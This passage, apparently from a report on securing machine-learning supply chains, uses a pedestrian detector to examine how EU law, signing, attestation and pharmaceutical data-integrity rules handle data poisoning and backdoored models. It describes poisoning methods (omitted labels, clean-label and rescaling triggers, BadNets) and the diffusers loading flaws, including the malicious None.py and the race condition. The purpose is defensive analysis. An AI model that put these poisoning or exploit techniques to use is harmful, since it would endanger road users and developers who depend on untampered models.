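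| Measure | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Spread images so that no labeller sees more than a small share | Choose a backbone whose publisher documents its training data |
| Detect | Have another firm relabel a random sample | Examine the weights for signs of a backdoor |
| Respond | Suspend the labeller's access and set her images aside | Stop releases that contain the backbone |
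| Resolve | Correct the labels and retrain | Replace the backbone and retrain |
| Control | Add a radar, so that braking does not depend on the camera alone | Add a second detector built on an unrelated backbone |

Of these measures, "control" is the most familiar to safety engineers. The draft defines it as limiting or containing the consequences of an attack over time, so that the system can keep operating at an acceptable risk. It is the only measure in the table that helps if nobody ever notices the attack.

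Some of the definitions are wider than the Act's wording. Model poisoning includes manipulating weights, architectures and training processes as well as pretrained components, so it covers adding an extra branch to the network. Integrity means "accuracy and completeness", so the labeller who omits boxes damages the dataset's integrity, which is not the case under the strict definition.

According to the table of contents, clause 11.4, "Poisoning resistance testing", starts on the same page as the clauses before and after it, so it takes up less than a page. That is enough room to require a provider to test for poisoning, but not to set out a detailed procedure. Adversarial testing, which concerns manipulated inputs, has four subclauses. A later clause deals with acceptance criteria, which a provider will need to be specific because a search for an unknown trigger has no obvious stopping point.

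One of the draft's principles is that eliminating all cybersecurity risks is impossible, and the draft does not guarantee protection against every attack. Another principle allows a provider to use alternatives where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it justifies them in its documentation. Both principles are consistent with the experiments, in which many removal methods failed or ruined the model. They also mean that a provider could comply fully, benefit from the legal presumption and still ship a backdoored network.

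The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity and data governance to other rules. An attacker who steals a labeller's password and changes her labels commits a conventional intrusion, poisons a dataset and creates labelling errors. The provider would have to coordinate three sets of requirements to deal with that one attack.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess a product's security risks and take them into account from planning to maintenance. They may not sell it with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and they must protect its data, programs and configuration from unauthorised changes. The ban on known vulnerabilities does not cover a backdoor that nobody has found.

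The rule on third-party components is more useful. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence so that these components do not compromise the product's security, and the duty extends to free open-source software. The recitals suggest four checks, depending on the risk:

- whether the component carries the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU rules
- whether it receives regular security updates
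- whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it
- whether it passes additional security tests

A free backbone will rarely have a CE mark or regular updates, and vulnerability databases are designed to record flaws in code, not learned behaviour. The manufacturer's due diligence therefore consists mostly of its own tests.

Manufacturers must also draw up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product's software. It must cover at least the top-level dependencies, which are the packages the product uses directly.

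Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. If a labelling firm tells a robot maker that an employee removed bounding boxes two years ago, the resulting weakness is not an actively exploited vulnerability unless there is reliable evidence that someone has used it. The removal may still be a severe incident, because that category includes attacks on a manufacturer's development process that put users at greater risk, so a cautious manufacturer would report it.

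### Do weights and datasets count as components?

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a component as hardware or software intended for integration into an electronic information system, and software as the part of such a system that "consists of computer code". A weights file consists mainly of numbers, so a manufacturer could argue that it is only data and that the code is the program that reads it.

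The opposite argument seems stronger, because the weights determine what the detector does, the program is useless without them, and replacing the file changes the product just as replacing the program would. If the narrow view prevailed, a manufacturer could avoid due diligence on the one part of the product that nobody can read. On either view, the manufacturer must guard the file against later tampering, because the law also requires protection of data in the product.

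A training dataset never becomes part of the product, so it seems not to count as a component, and the bill of materials need not mention it. The bill may not have to name the original backbone either, because after fine-tuning the product contains only the new weights. Common formats for bills of materials can now describe models and datasets, so a customer can ask for that information in a contract. Poisoned data still matter legally because the risk assessment must take the development phase into account.

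### How the two laws fit together

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats some high-risk AI systems as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. To qualify, the system and the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The Omnibus added a matching provision to the AI Act.

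The last condition refers back to Article 15, so a manufacturer that did nothing about poisoning could not demonstrate the required protection. According to *Recital 77*, also on Mishcon de Reya's site, the risk assessment for such a product should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities, including data poisoning. The manufacturer mainly avoids a second set of paperwork. Under *Recital 78*, it normally follows the AI Act's assessment procedure for both laws, with an exception for some critical products.

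The shortcut applies only to products covered by both laws, such as a lift that uses a learned camera system to keep its doors from closing on people. None of the three products below can use it directly.

### A car, a robot and a medical device

| | Passenger car | Industrial robot | Medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 10, 15 and 25 of the AI Act | Not directly | Not directly, but similar requirements to Articles 10 and 15 are due by August 2028 | Yes, from August 2028 |
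| Cyber Resilience Act | Excluded | Applies | Excluded |
| Main sector rules | Type approval, including UN regulations | Machinery Regulation | Medical Device Regulation |

Medical devices, such as software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans, are in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I and must meet the Act's requirements in full. The device maker counts as the provider when it sells the software under its own name. The maker needs a written agreement with the firm that labels its scans, but not with the university that published the open-source pretrained model the software is built on. The body that assesses the device must check the AI requirements at the same time.

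Two things could still weaken this duty. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product laws already give equal protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's requirements there. The Medical Device Regulation requires information security but does not mention training data, so it would be a poor substitute for Article 15(5). The Omnibus also left medical devices in Section A of the annex, but a Commission proposal from December 2025 would move them to Section B, where the AI Act hardly applies directly.

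The AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, such as a robot arm that slows down when its camera detects a person nearby, but the Commission has to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped, which is mostly right. The list of provisions to be carried over includes the rules on data governance and poisoning. It omits Article 25, which contains the duty to make written agreements with suppliers, so a robot maker that wants its labelling firm's records will have to negotiate for them.

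Until the new requirements arrive, the robot maker can rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act, which could include prEN 18282 once the Commission cites it. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an article by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, notes that no harmonised machinery standards on AI exist yet, but the general safety requirements still apply. From January 2027, these require manufacturers to identify software and data that are critical to safety and protect them from accidental or intentional corruption. A weights file fits that description well, but it is debatable whether the labels used to train the model do.

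The future AI requirements will also cover only high-risk systems, which in this case means those that need an outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires this assessment for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. A manufacturer could avoid the AI requirements by claiming that a network whose weights stay fixed after delivery does not evolve.

The car has the least protection under both laws. Vehicles are in Section B of the AI Act's annex, so the Commission only has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain future vehicle rules. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the EU's General Safety Regulation for vehicles, including parts designed for vehicles, such as the pedestrian detector. The Act may still apply to suppliers further up the chain. For example, a company that sells labelling software to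 many industries would have to make it secure, because the software was not designed for vehicles.

Type approval rules apply to the car instead. The General Safety Regulation makes emergency braking for pedestrians compulsory in new passenger cars, and UN Regulation 152 sets the tests. UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage security risks. UN Regulation 156, on software updates, requires them to record which software versions a vehicle type uses and keep data for checking that nobody has altered them. A carmaker can use these records to find which cars run a bad weights file, but not to find who labelled the images used to train it.

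Civil liability may give carmakers a stronger reason to guard against poisoning. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products first sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If a defective car injures someone, the carmaker cannot reduce what it owes the victim because a third party, such as a dishonest labeller, contributed to the harm. The carmaker could try to recover the money from its supplier, and the supplier from the labelling firm, but each would need records showing who changed which labels.

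## What do hashes, signatures and attestations prove?

Records of who changed which labels are useful in a dispute only if nobody could have altered them afterwards. Hashes and signatures can show that a dataset, model or record has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it, but not that the labels were correct or that the model has no backdoor. Other methods produce evidence about the training run itself, but they require trusting special hardware, repeating part of the training, or generating proofs that can take a thousand times as long as the training they cover.

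### One changed label among a million images

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short number called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. The same data always give the same digest, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Finding two different files with the same SHA-256 digest would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

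Suppose the supplier has a million street images, each with a label file that lists the boxes. Its software hashes each image together with its label file and writes the digests into a manifest, a list of everything in the dataset. It then hashes the digests in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single digest remains after 20 rounds. This structure is a hash tree, or Merkle tree, and the last digest is its root.

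Someone now deletes the bounding box around one pedestrian from the label file of image 412,907. The digest of that entry changes, and so do the 20 digests on its path to the root. Before the next run, the training software recomputes the root, finds that it doesn't match the recorded one, and stops the run. Comparing each entry with the manifest identifies the altered one, because the other 999,999 still match.

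This works only if the attacker cannot replace the root too, which is why the supplier signs it. A signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have:

signature = Sign(private key, root)

Verify(public key, root, signature) = valid or invalid.

An attacker can edit the label and rebuild the whole tree so that its hashes match, but cannot produce a valid signature for the new root without the private key.

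A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed these exact bytes. If an independent service also records the time of signing, the signature shows that the data existed by then. But if a labeller left out a box before the supplier built the manifest, the manifest contains the digest of the incomplete label, which will pass every later hash and signature check. If a colleague then adds the missing box, verification fails until someone signs the corrected version.

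Authenticity checks would catch someone who swaps a clean model for a backdoored one, but not a BadNets attacker who trains the model and signs it, or an insider who interferes before anyone signs. Advocates of signing sometimes forget this limit. For example, *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) attributes several attacks, including BadNets and the sabotage at ByteDance, to missing authenticity checks.

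### What the 2025 agency guidance recommends

*AI Data Security*, which the NSA wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, applies these tools to training data. It recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises the data sign the revision. It also recommends that organisations record changes in a signed ledger that allows only additions, and store images they have permanently resized or cropped as new entries. Whenever a training run accesses the database, they should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

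The rule on revisions would help most at the labelling firm. An employee who signs every edit with her own key can still leave out boxes, but a colleague without that key cannot make edits in her name. The supplier can therefore rely on the record of who edited what.

The guidance also recommends quantum-resistant signatures, because a large quantum computer could forge the kinds most companies use today. No such computer exists yet, but a car built now may still be checking signatures in fifteen years.

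The agencies offer less guidance on finding poisoned data. They suggest anomaly detection and filtering, but concede that for large general-purpose models it is "currently impractical to prescribe precise methods" for removing malicious data.

### Who signs models

A published model usually consists of several files, including weights, settings and sometimes code. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, recommends one signed manifest for the whole collection because separate signatures can become inconsistent with one another. Signing only some of the files also allows attacks such as the one described in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), which works through templates and metadata that publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the full release and verifying it at run time prevents this attack.

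The Open Source Security Foundation's Model Signing specification (OMS) uses a manifest of this kind. The signer can use an ordinary key, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore, according to OpenSSF (2025). With Sigstore, the signer does not have to guard a private key for years. A developer or training system logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a temporary key. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a log that nobody can edit unnoticed, so anyone can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

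If someone monitors the log, the company can discover models that a rogue insider has released in its name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as a way to stop such releases, but the log itself does not block them.

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Its instructions use DashCamNet, a detector for dashboard cameras, as the example, so a supplier can already start from a signed model similar to the one it needs. IBM signs its Granite language models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes work with Google to build signing into Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets.

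Hugging Face has long allowed publishers to sign individual changes to a repository. But *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that the platform did not expose its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the website to tell them whether a signature was valid. A supplier who does the same is trusting the platform instead of checking the publisher's signature independently. These announcements also cover only signing, and it is unknown how many customers verify the signatures. Most download scripts ignored image hashes, so signature verification may also be rare.

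NVIDIA signs a model just before publication, whereas CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the weights between the end of training and release. NVIDIA's signature identifies the model's publisher, who may not have trained it. For example, one of the signed models is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA also tells users to download the verification certificate from its own catalogue service, so an intruder who controlled that service might replace the model, signature and certificate together. A supplier should obtain the certificate once, confirm it by another route and keep its own copy.

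According to CoSAI, signing a model means that the risk of a distributor altering it is "completely eliminated". This is true if the customer knows which signer to expect and rejects any model without that signer's valid signature. A dishonest distributor could still offer an old version with a valid signature and a known flaw.

### Records of how a model was made

CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's bytes from claims about its origin and its properties, such as a test score. An attestation can carry any of these. In the in-toto format, which Sigstore uses, an attestation contains a file's digest and a statement about the file, and the author signs both together. For the pedestrian detector, the supplier's training system could attest that a weights file with a certain digest came from a particular training program, backbone and dataset, each with its own digest.

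How much to trust the attestation depends on who could have forged it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an OpenSSF framework, grades ordinary software builds by this criterion. The last column of the table applies the SLSA levels to training.

| SLSA build level | Requirement | Meaning for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build happened exists | An engineer could have written or changed the record |
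| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Someone would have to attack the platform or misuse it to forge the record |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds and keeps its signing key out of their reach | The training code cannot forge the record, even if it is malicious |

The levels fit training imperfectly. Even at level 3, SLSA requires only a best effort to list every input, so the record might omit extra images that a training script fetches while it runs. The level also does not extend to the inputs, so a level 3 record for the fine-tuned detector can name a backbone whose publisher kept no records. Support in the signing tools is also incomplete, since Sigstore describes datasets and training provenance as future steps.

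A bill of materials collects this information for the whole product. SPDX 3 and CycloneDX, the two main formats, have fields for models and datasets. For example, a supplier can use SPDX 3 to record that a model was "trainedOn" a particular dataset, or include a model card in CycloneDX that describes the training data and the model's limitations.

Sharif, in an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, objects that both formats document a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. This is slightly too harsh, because both can contain file digests and a company can sign the finished document. But the digests only let a customer check that it has the right files. The entry linking the weights to the dataset is still just the supplier's claim, and a signature makes it harder for the supplier to deny having made it.

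### Evidence from trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner cannot normally read or change. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the digest with a key its manufacturer built in, and a customer can check that signature. If the program also hashes its inputs and outputs, the attestation can show a carmaker that a certain program read dataset D and wrote weights W, without the supplier having to reveal D.

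*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this approach as fast but dependent on trust in the hardware vendor and the protected software. It is also harder to rely on when the suspected supplier owns the machine. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from up-to-date Intel servers, with physical access and equipment that cost less than $1,000. A dishonest supplier could use such a key to sign attestations for training that never took place. Running the training at an independent data centre would reduce this risk.

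Large training runs also use many machines. *Atlas* (2025), a framework that uses trusted hardware to record a model's history, lists coordination between several protected environments as future work. Fine-tuning a pedestrian detector may fit on one machine, which would make attestation easier for the supplier than for the publisher of the backbone.

### Repeating part of the training

A customer could rerun the training with the declared data and code and compare the weights. Even when the supplier has declared both truthfully, the weights often differ. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and the order can vary between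 runs or types of processor. Even a tiny difference in one weight completely changes the file's digest.

The developer can hold the order of operations, the software versions and the type of processor constant, though this usually reduces speed. The alternative is to accept small differences, but then a cheating trainer can try to hide changes within the tolerance.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid repeating the whole run. Their software seals each update step so that it can repeat the step exactly. It records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every step, together with a hash of the data, in a signed chain. It then repeats randomly chosen steps during training and compares the results. If it repeats each step with probability p, the chance that k false steps all escape is

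(1 − p)^k.

With p at 1%, one false step goes undetected 99% of the time, but 300 false steps all go undetected only 5% of the time. This formula leaves out the added protection from the fingerprints, which reveal many changes made between steps. On a language model with 2 billion weights, the method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

That is practical for a supplier, but the fast version depends on a weak assumption. The checking program runs on the trainer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge, extract or modify the program's deliberately obscured code. A supplier with a strong motive and plenty of time might be able to.

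The chain would still help an honest supplier, because it can show whether a given image was used in training. If the labelling firm discovers a dishonest employee, the supplier could find out which models were trained on images she had labelled. The supplier could not have used the chain to discover her, because a training step on a wrongly labelled image is still a valid step.

### Mathematical proof of training

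A zero-knowledge proof requires no trust in the trainer's hardware. The trainer first commits to the data and weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It then writes every calculation in a training step as equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. According to Xia and colleagues, anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds.

Creating the proof is the slow part. In tests of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, proving one step took 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. This was about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same factor applied to a detector that takes a day to fine-tune, the proof would take nearly three years on the same processor. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured also represent the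 model in whole numbers or fixed-point form, so a supplier would have to adapt its ordinary floating-point training.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reduces the computation needed by proving instead that the finished weights reach a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses, so the computation doesn't grow with the number of training steps. Xia and colleagues list a time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. The method could let a carmaker test a detector without seeing its weights, but a backdoored detector would pass unless the auditor happened to choose an image with the trigger.

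Proofs of every training step have a similar limit. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the data". Even a flawless proof that the declared dataset produced the weights does not reveal what the labeller omitted from that dataset, though those omissions also shaped the weights.

### When a valid signature misleads

In the simplest failure, an honest owner unknowingly signs something poisoned. If an outsider replaces web images before a publisher downloads them, the publisher trains on the replacements and signs the resulting backbone. HiddenLayer, which helped develop model signing, gives the SolarWinds attack as an example of the same problem, since customers trusted the malicious update partly because it carried a valid certificate.

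Attackers can also steal a key. Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, used driver software signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. Sigstore's keys are temporary, so stealing one is of little use, but an attacker who takes over the account behind them can request new ones. Corrupting an automated build process, as in the Ultralytics attack, is even more convenient because the process signs whatever it builds.

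When an account or domain name changes hands, the new owner can inherit the trust placed in the old one. In 2025, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, showed that outsiders could register the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts and publish models under them. Any software that still requested a model by its old name would receive the new owner's files. A signature helps only if the customer decides in advance whose signature to accept. IBM's instructions name one IBM address for this purpose. But if the domain in an accepted signer's address expired, the domain's new owner might be able to obtain a valid certificate for that address.

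### Flaws in the diffusers library

Verification can also succeed on one set of files while the computer loads another. In 2026, several flaws of this kind became public in diffusers, a Hugging Face library for models that generate images and video. A supplier might use such models to create rare street scenes. Some of these models come with their own code, which diffusers should run only if the user sets the trust_remote_code option.

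*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) explains that the library checked for custom code while downloading a model, then separately decided what to load. The paper describes two ways to exploit this. In one, the user had not named any custom code, so the loader inserted "None" into a file name and looked for None.py, a file the check did not look for. An attacker could put malicious code in that file and distribute it with a working model, and the user would notice nothing unusual.

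The other is a race condition. The library requested the settings file, checked it, and then requested the remaining files. Each request fetched the current version, so an attacker could change the repository in the gap of about 0.3 seconds between requests. The attacker cannot know when a particular victim will download the model, but could repeatedly make the change and reverse it. If a popular model had 10,000 first-time downloads a day, an average of 0.035 downloads would be in that gap at any moment, so the attacker would catch about one victim for every 29 attempts.

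Another researcher reported three variants, two of which affected models loaded from a folder on the user's computer. Debian's *CVE-2026-44513* traces all three to a check that ran in the download function instead of where the code loads. Version 0.38.0, released at the end of April 2026, moved the check to where the code loads. Zaban and Shani also reported a similar race in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. That race affects users who have already agreed to run a model's code.

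Signing alone would not have solved these problems. A malicious publisher can sign None.py with the other files, and a signature check on the first download does not cover files the library fetches later. A supplier should request one fixed version of a model, verify the complete local copy and load that same copy from a location nobody else can write to. It also needs the corrected library, since keeping the files locally did not prevent every variant.

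Training data can also change after verification. In an attack by Han and colleagues, the trigger appears only when the training software shrinks the images. The digest of the full-size image still matches, so the supplier would have to inspect the shrunken images to find the trigger.

### From the camera to the car

The table follows the pedestrian detector through a pipeline in which every company signs its work and every recipient verifies it.

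| Step | What a successful check shows | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The images came from a fleet car and have not changed since | Someone may have staged the scene |
| Labelling | Which employee made each edit | She may have left out boxes |
| Backbone | The expected publisher released these files | Its training images may have been poisoned |
| Fine-tuning | The training system recorded these inputs and this output | The record may omit an input, or an intruder may control the system |
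| Compression | The supplier produced the smaller file from the approved one | Rounding may have activated a dormant backdoor |
| Delivery | The carmaker received the file that the supplier signed | It may be an older version with a known fault |
| Start-up | The car has the file that the carmaker approved | The file may change between the check and its use |

A compressed model needs its own signature because compression changes almost every byte, so the signature on the original weights no longer matches. The new attestation should include the digests of both the original and compressed files. Otherwise nobody can connect the file in the car to the file that the supplier tested.

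The final check takes place in the car. In secure boot, a small program that the chip's manufacturer has fixed in place verifies the next program before starting it, and each program verifies the one after it. Carmakers developed this for code, and a weights file may sit in a separate storage area that the chain does not cover. The carmaker should ensure that the software also verifies the weights, preferably after copying them into the memory the detector runs from. The car also needs a version counter that cannot go backwards, so that an attacker cannot reinstall an old file whose signature is still valid.

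The time hashing takes should not be a serious obstacle. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing a language model with 1.6 billion weights took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that rate, a ResNet50 backbone with about 25 million weights would take less than half a second, although a car's processor may be slower. Their software hashes models on a graphics processor as the models load. This is up to 269 times faster than the ordinary method and also shortens the time between checking a model and using it.

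## What do pharmaceutical data-integrity rules add for training data?

Hashes and signatures protect existing records, but they don't stop a dishonest labeller from creating a false one. Medicines regulators have dealt with that problem for years, because employees of drug makers falsified records in their ordinary work. The resulting rules would help the pedestrian detector's supplier find such a labeller, since they call for a record of who did what and an independent check of it. They help much less with scraped images and automatic labels. They also apply only to medicines, so a carmaker that wanted this protection would have to write it into its contracts.

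### Where the rules came from

A drug maker shows the quality of a batch largely through records of tests and production steps. Since 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sent a growing number of warning letters about such records, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2018). Inspectors found that companies had disabled change logs, discarded results, and repeated tests until a sample passed. Some batch records carried the signatures of people who had not done the review, and others described work that nobody had done.

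RAPS's *Data Integrity Q&A* reports that such violations also led to import alerts and consent decrees, which are court-enforced settlements. The FDA responded with guidance, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018). The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Guidance on GxP data integrity* (2018) to address failures that it and its foreign partners had found during inspections. It had already supported World Health Organization guidance and co-chaired a working group at PIC/S, an international scheme of medicines inspectorates (MHRA, 2016).

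Many of the people behind these records presumably had permission to use the equipment and software. Regulators therefore use "data integrity" more broadly than security engineers do. A false entry violates it even if the person who made it was authorized to make entries, as is the labeller who leaves out boxes.

### Nine principles for one labelled image

The FDA's guidance, as quoted in FDAnews' *FDA Releases Data Integrity Guidance in Q&A Format*, requires data to be "attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, an original or true copy, and accurate", abbreviated as ALCOA. MHRA's *Good manufacturing practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015) lists the same five requirements and explains "legible" as permanent. ALCOA+ adds complete, consistent, enduring and available, which the glossary of PIC/S's draft *Annex 11* (July 2025) describes as already implicit in the original five.

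Regulators wrote the principles for drug records. Applied to one image in the pedestrian detector's dataset, they could work as follows.

| Principle | What the supplier would have on record | Mistake or attack it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | Who drew, changed and approved each box | One labeller who leaves out far more boxes than her colleagues |
| Legible | Labels that a reviewer can still open, with the guidelines in force at the time | A class code that changed meaning, so that pedestrians became cyclists |
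| Contemporaneous | The time of each action, logged as it happened | An approver who "reviewed" 400 images in a minute |
| Original | A link to the unaltered frame from the car's camera | A trigger that someone added to the image before labelling |
| Accurate | The result of a second, independent labelling | A missing box |
| Complete | Every frame received, including rejected ones and the reason for rejection | Someone who quietly removed the images of people in wheelchairs |
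| Consistent | Events in a plausible order, and one set of guidelines for all teams | A label that changed after its approval |
| Enduring | Logs that last as long as the cars need support | A firm that deletes its logs when the project ends |
| Available | Records that the supplier can search at short notice | A firm that cannot list the images a dismissed employee worked on |

Only the accuracy check requires someone to compare the boxes with the picture. Software can check much of the rest from the records alone, which takes little effort even for a large dataset. But a firm could then pass most of those checks without anyone having looked at the pictures.

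### Accounts, administrators and audit trails

A labelling firm that promises all nine properties still needs practical controls to deliver them. The draft Annex 11 sets out such controls. It would replace the current annex on computerised systems in the guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines. According to ECA Academy's *Drafts of EU GMP Guideline Annex 11, Annex 22 and Chapter 4*, validation dominates the current annex, while the draft gives more space to security, access management and audit trails.

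Under the draft, every user has a personal account, and a shared account violates data integrity unless it is read-only. People who do the work cannot also administer the system, and nobody has more access than the job needs. Managers regularly confirm that each employee should still have access.

An audit trail is an automatic log of what users do. For each change, it records the user, the time, and the old and new values, and the system asks the user for a reason. Nobody can edit the trail. Only an administrator who takes no part in the work can switch it off, and doing so creates an entry. Someone not directly involved in the work then reviews the trail, normally before the company releases the batch. For the pedestrian detector, the equivalent would be a review before training starts, because correcting a label afterwards means retraining.

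These controls are weak at catching omissions. If the labeller starts with a bare image and never draws the box, the system has no change to log. Having software propose boxes makes deliberate omissions easier to trace, because she then has to delete a box, and the audit trail records the deleted box, the time and her stated reason.

Under the draft, a drug maker that relies on a service provider remains fully responsible for the work and should audit or thoroughly assess the provider, depending on the risk. It should also be able to produce the provider's documents and explain them at its own site. A supplier that accepted the same terms would have to answer a carmaker's questions about missing boxes itself, rather than refer the carmaker to the labelling firm.

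### What the AI draft requires

The companion draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers machine-learning models in critical manufacturing uses, such as a camera system that accepts or rejects vials. It has detailed sections on test data but none on the quality or origin of training data. Annex 11 only partly fills that gap. It clearly covers the vial images while they serve as production records, but a drug maker could argue that it doesn't cover the copies sent to a labelling firm to build a model.

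The test-data rules are stricter than anything in the published traffic-sign example for ISO/PAS 8800. Companies should verify test labels through a process that ensures "a very high degree of correctness", such as review by several independent experts, and should justify every item they exclude. The draft advises against generating test data or labels with AI. Access controls and an audit trail protect the test set, and the company records when and how many times it has used the data. That count would reveal a supplier that kept retesting until its detector passed, a practice the FDA found in laboratories.

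Staff who have had access to the test data should also stay out of training the same model. If that is impossible, they may train it only with a colleague who has not had access. The rule is clearly meant to stop developers from tuning a model to its test data. If the supplier counts labelling as part of training, the rule also prevents one dishonest labeller from leaving the same boxes out of both the training and test sets.

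A cleanly labelled test set would be most useful against subpopulation poisoning. The draft calls for enough test data in each relevant subgroup to measure performance with statistical confidence. Testing would therefore catch a detector poisoned to miss people in wheelchairs, if wheelchair users are one of the subgroups. A detector with a backdoor would still pass, because nobody can define a subgroup for a trigger they don't know about. The draft also recommends recording which features of a test image led to each decision, but this wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because the trigger isn't in the test images.

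Proving that test data are independent is harder when someone else trained part of the model. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, sees a conflict between the independence requirement and large language models, whose training data are unknown. A public backbone without records of its training data poses the same difficulty. The draft allows a company to avoid this problem by collecting its test data after training has finished. For example, street images that the supplier records after downloading the backbone cannot have been part of its pretraining.

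Annex 22 applies only to static models, whose weights stay fixed in use. Models that keep learning should not be used for critical applications, so an attacker could not poison an approved model through the data it processes in the factory. This protection may not last, as GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reassessing the exclusion of adaptive and generative models. The agency held an expert workshop on the subject in June and July 2026. If the final text allows models that learn in use, the lack of rules on training data will matter much more.

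### Status of the drafts

The consultation on both annexes ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. It drew about 1,300 comments on Annex 22 (Pharmaceutical Online, *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*) and about 2,900 on Annex 11 (Paris, 2026, in *European GMP Regulations*). EMA's *3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) schedules delivery of both final texts to the European Commission for the last quarter of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, list publication of Annex 22 for early 2027. Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, and its wording may change.

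Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* explains that under EU regulations for veterinary medicines, the former guidance has been legally binding since 16 July 2026, including the parts on computerised systems and data integrity.

Regulators have also begun to extend this kind of record-keeping to the data behind AI models. The FDA and EMA have agreed on ten principles for AI in drug development, which cover the whole life of a medicine, including manufacturing. The principles require companies to be able to trace all their data sources and to document every stage of a model's development, as the Russian trade site PharmaPractice reports in *Регуляторы США и ЕС согласовали правила применения ИИ в разработке лекарств*. They are a general framework and don't specify how to make a training image traceable.

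### Scraped images, automatic labels and honest records of poison

Pharmaceutical data-integrity controls depend on people who log in and can explain what they did. For an image from the web, the audit trail starts with the engineer who downloaded it, and the person who posted it remains unknown. The requirement that data be "original" also means much less if the site has resized or replaced the image since the dataset's publisher listed it.

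The rules also fit automatic labels poorly. The draft Annex 11 requires an audit trail of manual actions, so if a model labels a million images, a literal reading would require an entry only for the engineer who started the run. The supplier could also record the model version and settings used for each label. It could then find all the labels a faulty version had produced, but it still wouldn't know who had corrupted that version.

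A poisoned image can also have good records. If the labeller leaves out a box while using her own account and a hurried colleague approves the image, the record meets every principle except accuracy, and nobody will notice the missing box unless a third person looks at the image.

In a clean-label attack, the label is correct too. Comparing the image with the original camera frame would reveal a change the attacker made after recording. If the attacker staged the scene in the street, however, the original frame already contains it, and the data satisfies all nine data-integrity principles.

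### Reviewing a million images

If a second labeller took 30 seconds to check each image for accuracy, a million images would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work. The pharmaceutical drafts do not require anything comparable. Annex 11 says that reviewing every entry in an audit trail "may not be effective" and recommends reviews targeted by risk. According to the MHRA's guidance, quoted in Brennan's *Data Integrity* (2018), that risk depends on how easily someone could delete, amend or exclude data without authority, and on the chance of detection.

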